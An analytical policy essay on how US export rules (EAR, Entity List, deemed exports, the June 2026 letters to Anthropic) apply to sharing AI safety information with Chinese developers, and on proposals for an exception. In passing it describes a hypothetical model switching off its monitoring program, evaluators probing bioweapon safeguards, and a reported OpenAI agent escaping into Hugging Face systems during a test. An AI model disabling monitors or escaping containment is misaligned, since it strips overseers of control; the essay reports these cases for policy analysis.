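# Whether US Export Rules Should Include an Exception for AI Safety Information

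## How do US export rules treat information?

United States export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. A company may need a government license to ship a machine tool to Shanghai, to email the tool's drawings there, or to have an engineer explain them to a foreign visitor. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In that act, Congress told the department to keep lists of sensitive items and threatening foreign parties, and to license exports accordingly.

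Companies that build advanced AI learn things about its dangers that developers in China may also need to know. The question of whether the EAR should contain a standing permission to share this safety information concerns three kinds of document. An incident alert is an urgent warning that an AI system has malfunctioned, or that someone has stolen or misused it, in a way that could cause large-scale harm. One example would be a message that thieves have copied a model skilled at hacking computer networks. An evaluation protocol is a written method for testing whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes one from the AI developer Anthropic, in which evaluators give a model the multistep task of designing pathogen sequences and drafting matching lab protocols. An alignment finding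 is a research result on making a model do what its developers and users intend, such as an unpublished discovery that a certain change in the training data stops a model from hiding its mistakes.

### What counts as technology

The EAR cover information only if it is "technology", a term defined more narrowly than in everyday use. Under the U.S. Code, technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", and an item can be a commodity, software or other technology. BIS's regulations also use the word "necessary", and add activities such as installation, maintenance and repair. The information can take any form, including speech, formulae, diagrams and whatever a visitor can read off a screen.

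BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes information that does not meet the definition of technology. This matters most for incident alerts. An alert reporting only that someone has stolen a model does not help anyone build or run one, so it is probably not technology. The answer is less clear if the alert also explains how the model works or how to repair the fault.

A second term, "required", is often confused with "necessary" but has a narrower meaning. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* page reproduces the regulation that uses it, under which the export of technology "required" for items on the government's control list is controlled according to the provisions for each category of item. BIS defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In its example, a product needs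 a license if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product above the threshold, so only D and E are "required". By the same reasoning, a testing method that works equally well on a small uncontrolled model and a powerful controlled one is arguably not "required" technology for the powerful one, though the example concerns production techniques and BIS might treat a test differently.

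A safety document can also contain technology for something other than AI. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the EAR control proprietary information on producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and the toxin ricin. A protocol for testing a model's knowledge of ricin may therefore need a license because of the chemistry it contains, regardless of how the rules treat its AI content.

### Exports that never leave the building

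An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner. A reexport is a shipment or transmission of that item from one foreign country to another. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which the law treats as an export to Canada.

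BIS treats a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It therefore treats a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada as Canadian. Someone with a US green card is not a foreign person, so a release to that person in the United States is not an export.

### When an export needs a license

Almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", a phrase that misleads people because it means only that BIS has jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the ten general prohibitions at the core of the system, a transaction needs no license unless a rule imposes one.

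The best-known source of export license requirements is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an export control classification number and gives the reasons for control. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a country chart to see whether a license is necessary. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are classified as EAR99. Most EAR99 items can go to most places without a license, but they remain subject to rules about who receives them and what the recipient does with them, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*.

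The Entity List is the most important of these for a sender dealing with China. It names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which items need a license. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed entities, but in November 2025 it suspended that change until November 9, 2026. Anyone writing to a subsidiary of a listed firm now has to check whether BIS has renewed the suspension.

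Other rules concern the recipient's purpose. BIS restricts exports for military-intelligence uses and users in China, and for certain supercomputer and chip-manufacturing uses. A broader rule covers military users, but BIS's slides explaining it say that for China it applies only to specific items from the control list, unless the agency has told the exporter otherwise. Under that rule alone, an EAR99 alignment finding could go to an ordinary Chinese military laboratory without a license.

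Under a separate rule, US persons may not knowingly support weapons of mass destruction programs, or military-intelligence users in China, and BIS applies this even when the item involved is outside the EAR. An engineer who posts a paper publicly could still break the rule by teaching a Chinese military-intelligence unit how to apply it. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that an evaluation researcher who gets a model to describe steps toward a biological weapon might fear having "assisted" in the weapon's design. They think this plainly should not count as assistance, but they want BIS to confirm it.

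BIS can also create a license requirement by letter. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Commerce notify persons individually that an export needs a license, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter. A company that receives one may need a license to send a document it could send freely the day before, while a competitor with a near-identical document but no letter faces no such requirement.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and require authorization for virtually any export of military technical data, including data on militarized biological agents. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the ITAR also count every citizenship a foreign person has ever held, while the EAR count only the latest citizenship or permanent residency.

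### Exclusion, exception and license

Debates about a "safety exemption" tend to run together legal devices that work quite differently.

An exclusion puts information outside the EAR, so the sender has no EAR conditions to meet or EAR records to keep. The main exclusion is for published information. BIS counts technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example on an open website or at a conference that anyone interested can attend. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that a researcher sends to a foreign co-author or a journal editor before publication, provided the researcher intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

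The EAR also exclude fundamental research, which means results in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, that are intended for publication, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A company laboratory can qualify, but a result becomes subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep it proprietary. Some kinds of review before publication do not affect the exclusion, such as a short delay to protect patent rights or a sponsor's check that the paper does not disclose the sponsor's own data. But if an AI company withholds hazardous details after a review, those details are subject to the EAR for as long as the company withholds them. A smaller exclusion for work on technical standards covers EAR99 technology and some listed technology if the standard is or will be public.

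The EAR therefore restricts private sharing of safety information more than publication. If a company posts an alignment finding on its website, the finding is outside the EAR, even though every laboratory in China can read it. If the company thinks the details are too dangerous for general release and wants to send them privately to one Chinese developer, it loses the exclusion and has to work through all the rules above. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* similarly argues that a chatbot's answer to one particular user is not published merely because anyone can use the chatbot.

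For an individual license, the exporter applies and the government decides on that specific transaction. The U.S. Code sets a goal of generally deciding within 30 days and prohibits application fees. Bloomfield and colleagues put the initial wait at a month or more, although BIS can grant multiyear licenses for repeated transfers to the same recipients. A month may be tolerable for an evaluation protocol, but it is clearly too long for an alert about a theft in progress.

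A license exception is standing permission from BIS to export information that is subject to the EAR and would otherwise need a license. Exporters don't apply for it. They judge for themselves whether they meet the stated conditions, and breaching those conditions is a violation. A "dedicated exception" for AI safety information would be a license exception of this kind.

BIS could create an exception for AI safety information without a new law, because the U.S. Code already allows the Secretary of Commerce to create exceptions "as warranted" to further the statute's objectives. Those objectives include stopping unauthorized technology transfers, particularly to countries that may pose a significant threat to US security, so BIS would have to argue that sharing this information with Chinese developers serves US security and not just safety in general.

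A new license exception would also have limited reach. License exceptions in the EAR lift only three of the ten general prohibitions, which cover listed items going to listed destinations and certain foreign-made products. With a few stated exceptions, they leave in place the rules on end users, embargoes and support by US persons. BIS makes almost no license exceptions available for firms on the Entity List. One of the few allows certain items to go to listed Indian and Pakistani entities to keep civil aircraft flying safely. BIS has therefore accepted in principle that a safety need can justify an exception for a listed party, but only for aircraft and only in those two countries. To cover a listed Chinese AI developer, BIS would have to write the new exception and also amend either the Entity List provisions or the firm's own entry.

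### One memo, two recipients

Suppose a model being tested at an American AI company switches off the program monitoring it. An engineer at the company writes a memo describing the failure and the change in training that fixed it. The company does not plan to publish the memo, and the engineer emails it to a firm in Beijing.

The email is an export because it sends the memo out of the country. The description of the failure may not be technology, but the training fix plausibly is, because it is information for developing a model. No exclusion applies to a private memo, so the engineer has to classify it. If it is "required" technology for something on the control list, and the country chart shows a license requirement for China, she needs a license or an applicable exception. If no entry on the list describes the memo, it is EAR99, and its content alone does not trigger a license requirement.

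She still has to check the firm. If it is on the Entity List and its entry extends to all items subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 memo needs a license. She also needs a license if she knows that the firm will use the memo for military intelligence, or if her company has received an is-informed letter covering it. If none of these applies, she can send the memo without a license, so an exception for safety information would make no difference. If the Beijing firm then forwards the memo to an office in Singapore, that is a reexport, which requires classifying the memo and checking the recipient again.

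Now she hands the same memo to a colleague in San Francisco, a Chinese citizen on a work visa. This is a deemed export to China. A listed technology that needs a license for Beijing will generally need one here too, while the content of an EAR99 memo will not trigger a license requirement. The Entity List applies only if a listed organization is a party to the transaction, for instance because the colleague is collecting the memo on its behalf. The colleague is a foreign person under the deemed-export rule but a "US person" under the rule against supporting military intelligence, because BIS includes anyone physically in the United States. If he later takes the memo to Beijing, he is making an ordinary export and has to ask who will read it there.

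## Which AI safety information needs a license to reach a Chinese developer today?

Most unpublished AI safety information can go to most Chinese developers without a license, because the Commerce Control List has no entry for general AI models or for methods of training them. A license is required mainly when the recipient is on the Entity List, when the document contains weapons science, or when BIS has sent the company a letter requiring one. An exception would therefore affect a fairly small amount of information, although some of the recipients and documents involved are important.

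### The control on model weights has gone

Until November 2026, the control list had an entry for AI models, 4E091. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to limit the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models. The entry covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a license to send weights anywhere in the world if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations, and BIS would have presumed that it should refuse applications.

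The entry covered only model weights, and not all of them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. A memo on how to correct a model's behavior contains no weights, so the entry would probably not have covered it.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, but a press release cannot repeal a regulation. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) still treated the rule as legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded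 the rule on November 19, 2026, which ended the doubt about new exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed entry 4E091.

The November rule also restricts exports of advanced chips to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It adds no new controls on models. Exporting advanced chip technology to China still requires a license, so a safety report that disclosed an unpublished chip design could be controlled. An ordinary alignment memo contains no such technology and is most likely EAR99.

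### The recipient often matters more than the document

BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that Zhipu and its affiliates advance China's military modernization through AI research. An alignment memo that could ordinarily go to an unlisted Beijing firm without a license therefore needs one to go to Zhipu. The notice, which FR Tracker reproduces, requires a license for "all items subject to the EAR", even EAR99 ones. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

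In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing Innovation Wisdom to the list on the same terms as Zhipu, saying they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes (Federal Register, 2025). Huawei, which makes AI chips and trains its own models, was already listed, according to an earlier notice (Federal Register, 2025).

The academy's listing complicates efforts to increase contact on safety. The academy is a nonprofit, and *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that it protested the listing, saying that its research is publicly accessible and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. American researchers can still discuss published work with it. But if they want to send it an unpublished technical memo after such a dialogue, their company or university needs a license,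 which it will probably not get.

An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer, and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The panel voted in 2025, according to a Reuters account relayed in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), but the vote did not become public until June 2026. A company sharing alignment findings with DeepSeek in the months between could not have known how close it was to needing a license. A listing is easier to make than to undo because, as BIS explains, the committee that runs the list adds firms by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

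The US government has put Alibaba and one of its subsidiaries on different lists, which are easy to confuse. In June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba a "Chinese military company", according to Frontado's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026). That designation does not create an EAR license requirement, though a careful exporter would probably treat it as a reason to ask more questions about military use. On November 24, BIS put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List over suspected diversion of AI chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names the subsidiary and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, but not Alibaba itself.

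A company's listing does not extend to its parent. It would extend to firms at least half owned by listed entities under a rule that is currently suspended. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension only to January 10, 2027. If the suspension lapses then, a subsidiary that can receive an EAR99 memo without a license in December may need one for the same memo by mid-January.

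### When advice counts as help with training

Information shared with an unlisted firm may still need a license if it helps the firm train a model. BIS (2025) warned in a May 13 policy statement that Americans may need a license to provide "any 'support'" for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China. The warning is based on the rule against support by US persons, which can apply even to published information.

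BIS introduces the list of activities in its warning by saying they may require a license when there is "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Read alone, the item about support seems to require only knowledge that the help may assist training for a Chinese company. The more natural reading also requires knowledge of one of those uses, since the introduction governs the whole list and the underlying rules are about weapons and military intelligence. A cautious lawyer might still worry about the broader reading. BIS adds that exporters may not "self-blind", meaning they cannot escape the rule by declining to ask what the model is for.

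This rule is more likely to cover alignment findings than other safety information. BIS describes training as feeding a model large quantities of data while using optimization algorithms to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. Many alignment methods train a model this way to make it more honest or obedient, so an engineer who shows a Chinese firm how to stop its model from hiding mistakes is plausibly supporting training. A warning that a model has been stolen does not support training, and a test that the firm runs on a finished model probably doesn't either, unless the firm uses the results to train the model again.

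### Tests that contain weapons science

Tests for biological and chemical weapons knowledge can need a license because of what they contain, even if the recipient isn't on any list. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, evaluators have to ask it for weapons information and know enough to judge the reply. Bloomfield and colleagues describe evaluators who write short questions about biological weapons, hold long conversations with a model about weapon designs, and record how easily they can get around its safeguards. The prompts, answers and final report may all contain controlled information. Later work on safeguards may also involve controlled information if engineers need to see the dangerous answers to block them.

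A protocol on ricin falls under the EAR, but one that reveals how to weaponize anthrax spores could fall under the State Department's ITAR, in which case a license exception in the EAR would not cover it.

Just Security argues that the legal definitions depend on what the information is, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. The exclusion for published information may not help either, because a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The test is decent evidence that models produce information of the controlled kind, but much weaker evidence that the information would work, because the institute did not build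 anything to check the answers.

Licensing is an obstacle even to work with allies. Bloomfield and colleagues note that AI companies try to finish these evaluations in weeks, and a first license may take longer. If so, the company can delay its product, leave foreign specialists off the team, or risk breaking the law. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

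Chinese recipients face stricter controls than most. Some biological technology can go without a license to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, but China is not a member. Even the exception that Bloomfield and colleagues propose might be limited to people from low-risk countries. The deemed-export rule applies the same controls to a Chinese national on a testing team in San Francisco. Companies can reduce the risk of a violation with a technology control plan, which combines staff screening, access limits and logs of what employees ask unreleased models. According to Just Security, such plans can work without excluding foreign staff altogether. But civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable for releasing controlled information even if it meant to comply.

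A company could probably send much of a typical test protocol without a license if it removed the scientific content. The number of attempts a model gets and the way graders combine their scores reveal nothing about making ricin. The reference answers and detailed marking guide might, but the recipient would have trouble running the test without them.

Cyber findings raise a similar problem. A bare warning that a model can find software flaws reveals little, but working attack code from a test may itself be controlled technology. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted access to the models themselves.

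### The June 2026 letters

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter. The letter required a license before Anthropic gave Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials believed there was a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

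Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

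Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions both grounds. It says that the definition of technology requires the models to be necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and that Lutnick had not identified one. It accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreign person. Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

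The letter conflicted most deeply with BIS's own earlier advice, because it treated access itself as something that needs a license. People use Anthropic's models over the internet, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the agency lacked it.

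For the two weeks before June 26, Anthropic needed a license before a foreign employee could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even to test it for safety. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for an approved list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes him reserving the right to change the approved list "at any time".

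Lutnick withdrew all the June 12 controls on June 30, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In his letter, which Reuters saw and DW described, he said one of his reasons was that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

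### How far a company can predict the law

A company can read the control list and the Entity List, but it cannot know what a future letter will require, and it usually cannot see letters sent to other companies because the government does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to particular Chinese parties. Chip exporters could at least guess which customers might prompt a letter. In June, however, an AI company that sold to the general public learned it needed a license for models that no export rule had restricted the day before.

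BIS has not promised to act differently next time. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the government's voluntary process for new models (S&P Global, 2026).

The June letter covered models, not documents. But section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS could use it to stop an EAR99 alignment memo from going to China. This would be less disruptive than the June letter, because the sender of a memo can choose each recipient. The uncertainty matters more for a standing arrangement, such as a multi-year promise to exchange incident alerts, since one letter could make the next message unlawful. A typical license exception would not solve this, because it would leave the military-intelligence rules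 in place.

### Six items and three recipients

The table applies when everything in it is unpublished, BIS has sent no letter, and the sender knows of no weapons or military-intelligence use. The listed firm's entry, like Zhipu's, covers all items subject to the EAR. The employee is a Chinese citizen without a green card who is not acting for a listed organization.

| Item | Unlisted Chinese firm | Listed Chinese firm | Chinese national employed in the US |
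|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that thieves have stolen a model, with no technical detail | No license | Probably no license, because the alert is probably not technology | No license |
| Alert that also explains the fault and how to repair it | No license | Probably needs a license. **Unsettled:** how much detail turns an alert into technology | No license |
| Protocol for testing whether a model deceives its users | No license | Probably needs a license. **Unsettled:** whether a test counts as information necessary to develop or use a model | No license |
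| Protocol for testing knowledge of ricin, with unpublished production details in the marking guide | Needs a license | Needs a license, with refusal likely | Needs a license, as a deemed export to China |
| Alignment finding that includes a change to training | No license. **Unsettled:** how much the sender must ask about the model's later use | Needs a license, with refusal likely | No license |
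| Online access to a closed model, so that the recipient can repeat a safety test | No license. **Unsettled:** whether BIS could lawfully require one by letter | **Unsettled:** BIS's older opinions suggest no license, and the June letter suggests the opposite | No license. **Unsettled:** whether BIS could lawfully require one by letter |

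## Who has proposed an exception, and for what?

The two main requests to loosen export rules for AI safety work are meant to help American companies test their own models with foreign experts. A separate group of writers wants the United States to exchange safety information with China, but they say little about export law. No prominent proposal would create an EAR exception letting an American company send safety information to a Chinese developer. Someone may have suggested one in a comment to BIS or in a law journal, but it has played no visible part in the debate.

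### An exception for biosecurity testing

Bloomfield and colleagues make the more detailed request, which starts from a staffing problem. Many of the best biosecurity experts come from Canada, Britain and the European Union, and licensing delays can keep them off a testing team. For example, a recent paper in *Science* by researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain exposed weaknesses in how suppliers screen orders for synthetic genetic material and helped to fix them.

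Their first recommendation is that BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which runs the ITAR, issue guidance. The agencies would confirm that good-faith evaluations serve US national security, explain which kinds of license to use, and guarantee a response time for license requests about evaluations.

Bloomfield and colleagues want standing permissions as well as guidance, because guidance would leave the license requirements in place. BIS would add a license exception to the EAR, and the State Department would add a matching exemption to the ITAR. Approved organizations could then share controlled information with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time. The permissions would cover "mitigations" as well as evaluations, so a team that found a problem in testing could keep working together on the safeguards. Bloomfield and colleagues focus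 on biology but want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear testing too, since companies usually test for all of these at the same time.

They suggest that the agencies might limit the permissions to people from specified low-risk jurisdictions. Companies might also have to screen staff, follow biosecurity protocols, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits. These are suggestions, so the geographical limit is not strictly part of the proposal. But if the agencies adopted it, China would almost certainly not count as low-risk, so the limit would also exclude Chinese citizens working in the United States.

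Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the underlying controls. A developer may be responsible for a deemed export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, and they think this gives companies a useful reason to test carefully. Their exception would protect the testing but keep that liability. It would not cover incident alerts, or alignment findings unrelated to weapons.

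### OpenAI's broader wording

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In it, Lehane (2025) asked BIS and the State Department's directorate either to issue "general authorizations" or to confirm that companies do not need them. The request covered exports, including deemed exports, for AI safety work on weapons of mass destruction "and other sensitive domains". The aim was to let US companies do "essential testing and other safety work with vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process. The request takes up two sentences of the eleven-page submission, which is mostly about electricity, factories and jobs.

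This covers more than the biosecurity proposal. "Other sensitive domains" could include hacking, and "other safety work" could include a training method that stops a model from explaining how to make nerve agents. An alignment finding about ordinary dishonesty would be harder to include unless BIS read "sensitive domains" very broadly.

The wording also doesn't specify who may receive the information. Lehane named no countries and proposed no low-risk list, so a determined lawyer could argue that a vetted engineer at a Beijing firm qualifies. I doubt OpenAI meant this, because the request concerns testing by US companies, and "personnel" suggests their own employees and contractors. In the same submission, OpenAI treats China as a rival and urges the government to close an "electron gap" with it in power generation. I would not count OpenAI as a supporter of sharing with Chinese developers.

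Lehane also did not specify a legal instrument. Under the EAR, a general authorization would most naturally be a license exception, which BIS would have to write into its regulations. Confirming that no authorization is needed would be an interpretation of the existing rules, which is easier to issue but probably gives companies less protection. BIS's published opinions on remote access did not prevent the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

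### Proposals for exchange with China

The proposals that do include China are about diplomacy, and their authors have mostly not addressed how an American company could lawfully take part.

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Karson and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed the plan closest to an incident-alert system. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls for a voluntary channel through which the two governments would notify each other when an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would cover the theft of model weights by criminals, but not a slow decline in a model's performance. The governments would handle attacks by one state on the other through different channels.

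Karson and Koh want a new line because the old ones are slow and can fail during political disputes. A call on the telephone link between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a midair collision near Hainan in 2001. They therefore prefer that civilians host the line and that the two sides use it regularly outside emergencies, so that it keeps working. In one version, the State Department would run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. China's Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

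Under this plan, an American company would not need to contact a Chinese developer. It could warn CAISI instead, which is not an export because CAISI is part of the US government. Officials would then decide what to tell Beijing. This channel might partly substitute for an exception, but it depends on companies being willing to report. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the government to exempt sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI from freedom-of-information requests. A company worried about public disclosure might hesitate further if its report could reach Beijing, and Karson and Koh do not say what control the company would have over what officials pass on.

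*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, is mainly about evaluation protocols. Knight and Singer want the two countries to coordinate testing by sharing their methods for finding dangers while withholding most of their findings. The two sides could discuss how to organize red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, and when to use language models instead of human testers. They could also compare methods for laboratory studies that measure whether people perform biological tasks faster or more accurately with AI.

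Knight and Singer would have each side withhold the exact methods that get a model to misbehave and the precise biological or chemical knowledge that makes a model's answer dangerous. On safeguards, they would allow discussion of content filters and usage restrictions, because engineers can discuss these without revealing how a model works. They would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, which probably rules out a good deal of alignment research.

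Their plan would need an exception mainly for recipients on the Entity List, since much of what they would share can already go to unlisted Chinese firms. They suggest bringing in experts from Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution. An American participant would have to check each institution against the Entity List before sending it unpublished technology.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose the broadest exchange. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare testing protocols, red-teaming methods and ways of reducing the risks they find. They explicitly include alignment and techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. They would start with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction,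 and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

The Brookings version takes its format from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the approach as modest and pragmatic. In the Brookings version, each government adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is a good idea, and neither makes its restraint conditional on the other's. American officials could explain a testing method without asking for anything in return.

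MacCarthy and Schonander do not say what legal authority would cover the technical material. This omission matters more for alignment than for incident alerts, because the most useful alignment findings are often unpublished and belong to companies. Officials can describe only what companies have disclosed, and probably can't answer detailed questions about training as well as the engineers who did it. If company engineers joined the talks to answer those questions, they would have to check both their material and their counterparts under the EAR.

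### Objections to mixing safety with export controls

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the US-China safety talks. They worry that the talks would turn into bargaining, with the US offering better chips if China restricted its open-source models. They also object to using the talks as a second set of export controls that would hold back Chinese AI in the name of safety.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who also wants the dialogue to "not cover export controls". McGuire favors tighter technology controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and he thinks that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". But he expects more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander do, and wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest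 ones on American capabilities. They think this treats the dialogue too much like arms control.

Neither position rules out an exception for safety information, because BIS could write one without negotiating with China or putting chips on the agenda. But that doesn't make McGuire a supporter, since someone who wants the largest possible lead has good reason to oppose any exception that passes useful technology to Chinese developers. The passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote don't address such an exception.

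Another doubt is that safety technology is often dual-use, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns. This is an argument for starting with less technical exchanges, and it is part of the reason Knight and Singer would withhold specific testing tactics.

In Congress, the pressure is for more controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe members who want tough new limits on what companies can sell to China and on who can use American technology in data centers elsewhere. These limits target hardware and computing power, and MacCarthy and Schonander believe the same members could support safety work between governments. Persuading them to accept a standing permission for companies would be harder, because members who distrust Chinese developers would have to trust each American company to judge what it may send.

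Access to models is even more contentious than access to documents. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda. If a Chinese developer wanted to repeat an American safety test on the original model, the company that made it would therefore probably refuse before any license question arose.

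### Chinese views

Chinese advocates of cooperation also want technical exchange, but they see American technology restrictions as part of the problem. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao sees room for agreement on evaluation methods, incident reporting and what developers should test before release. For emergencies, Xiao would begin with named contact points in the relevant agencies, which is less ambitious than the IAPS channel but could grow into something similar.

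Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also says researchers should be able to meet, online or in third countries, without fear of "political, regulatory, or reputational consequences" for themselves or their employers. This concern is close to the one behind an exception, but Xiao does not ask Washington to change the EAR. Xiao criticizes Beijing, too, for not publicly setting out an agenda for the talks, which left the Americans to shape much of it.

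One of Xiao's examples involves Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the Entity List that now calls itself Z.ai. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain it. Export rules did not stop anyone in America from downloading the model, but OpenAI would have needed a license to send Z.ai an unpublished technical account of the escape.

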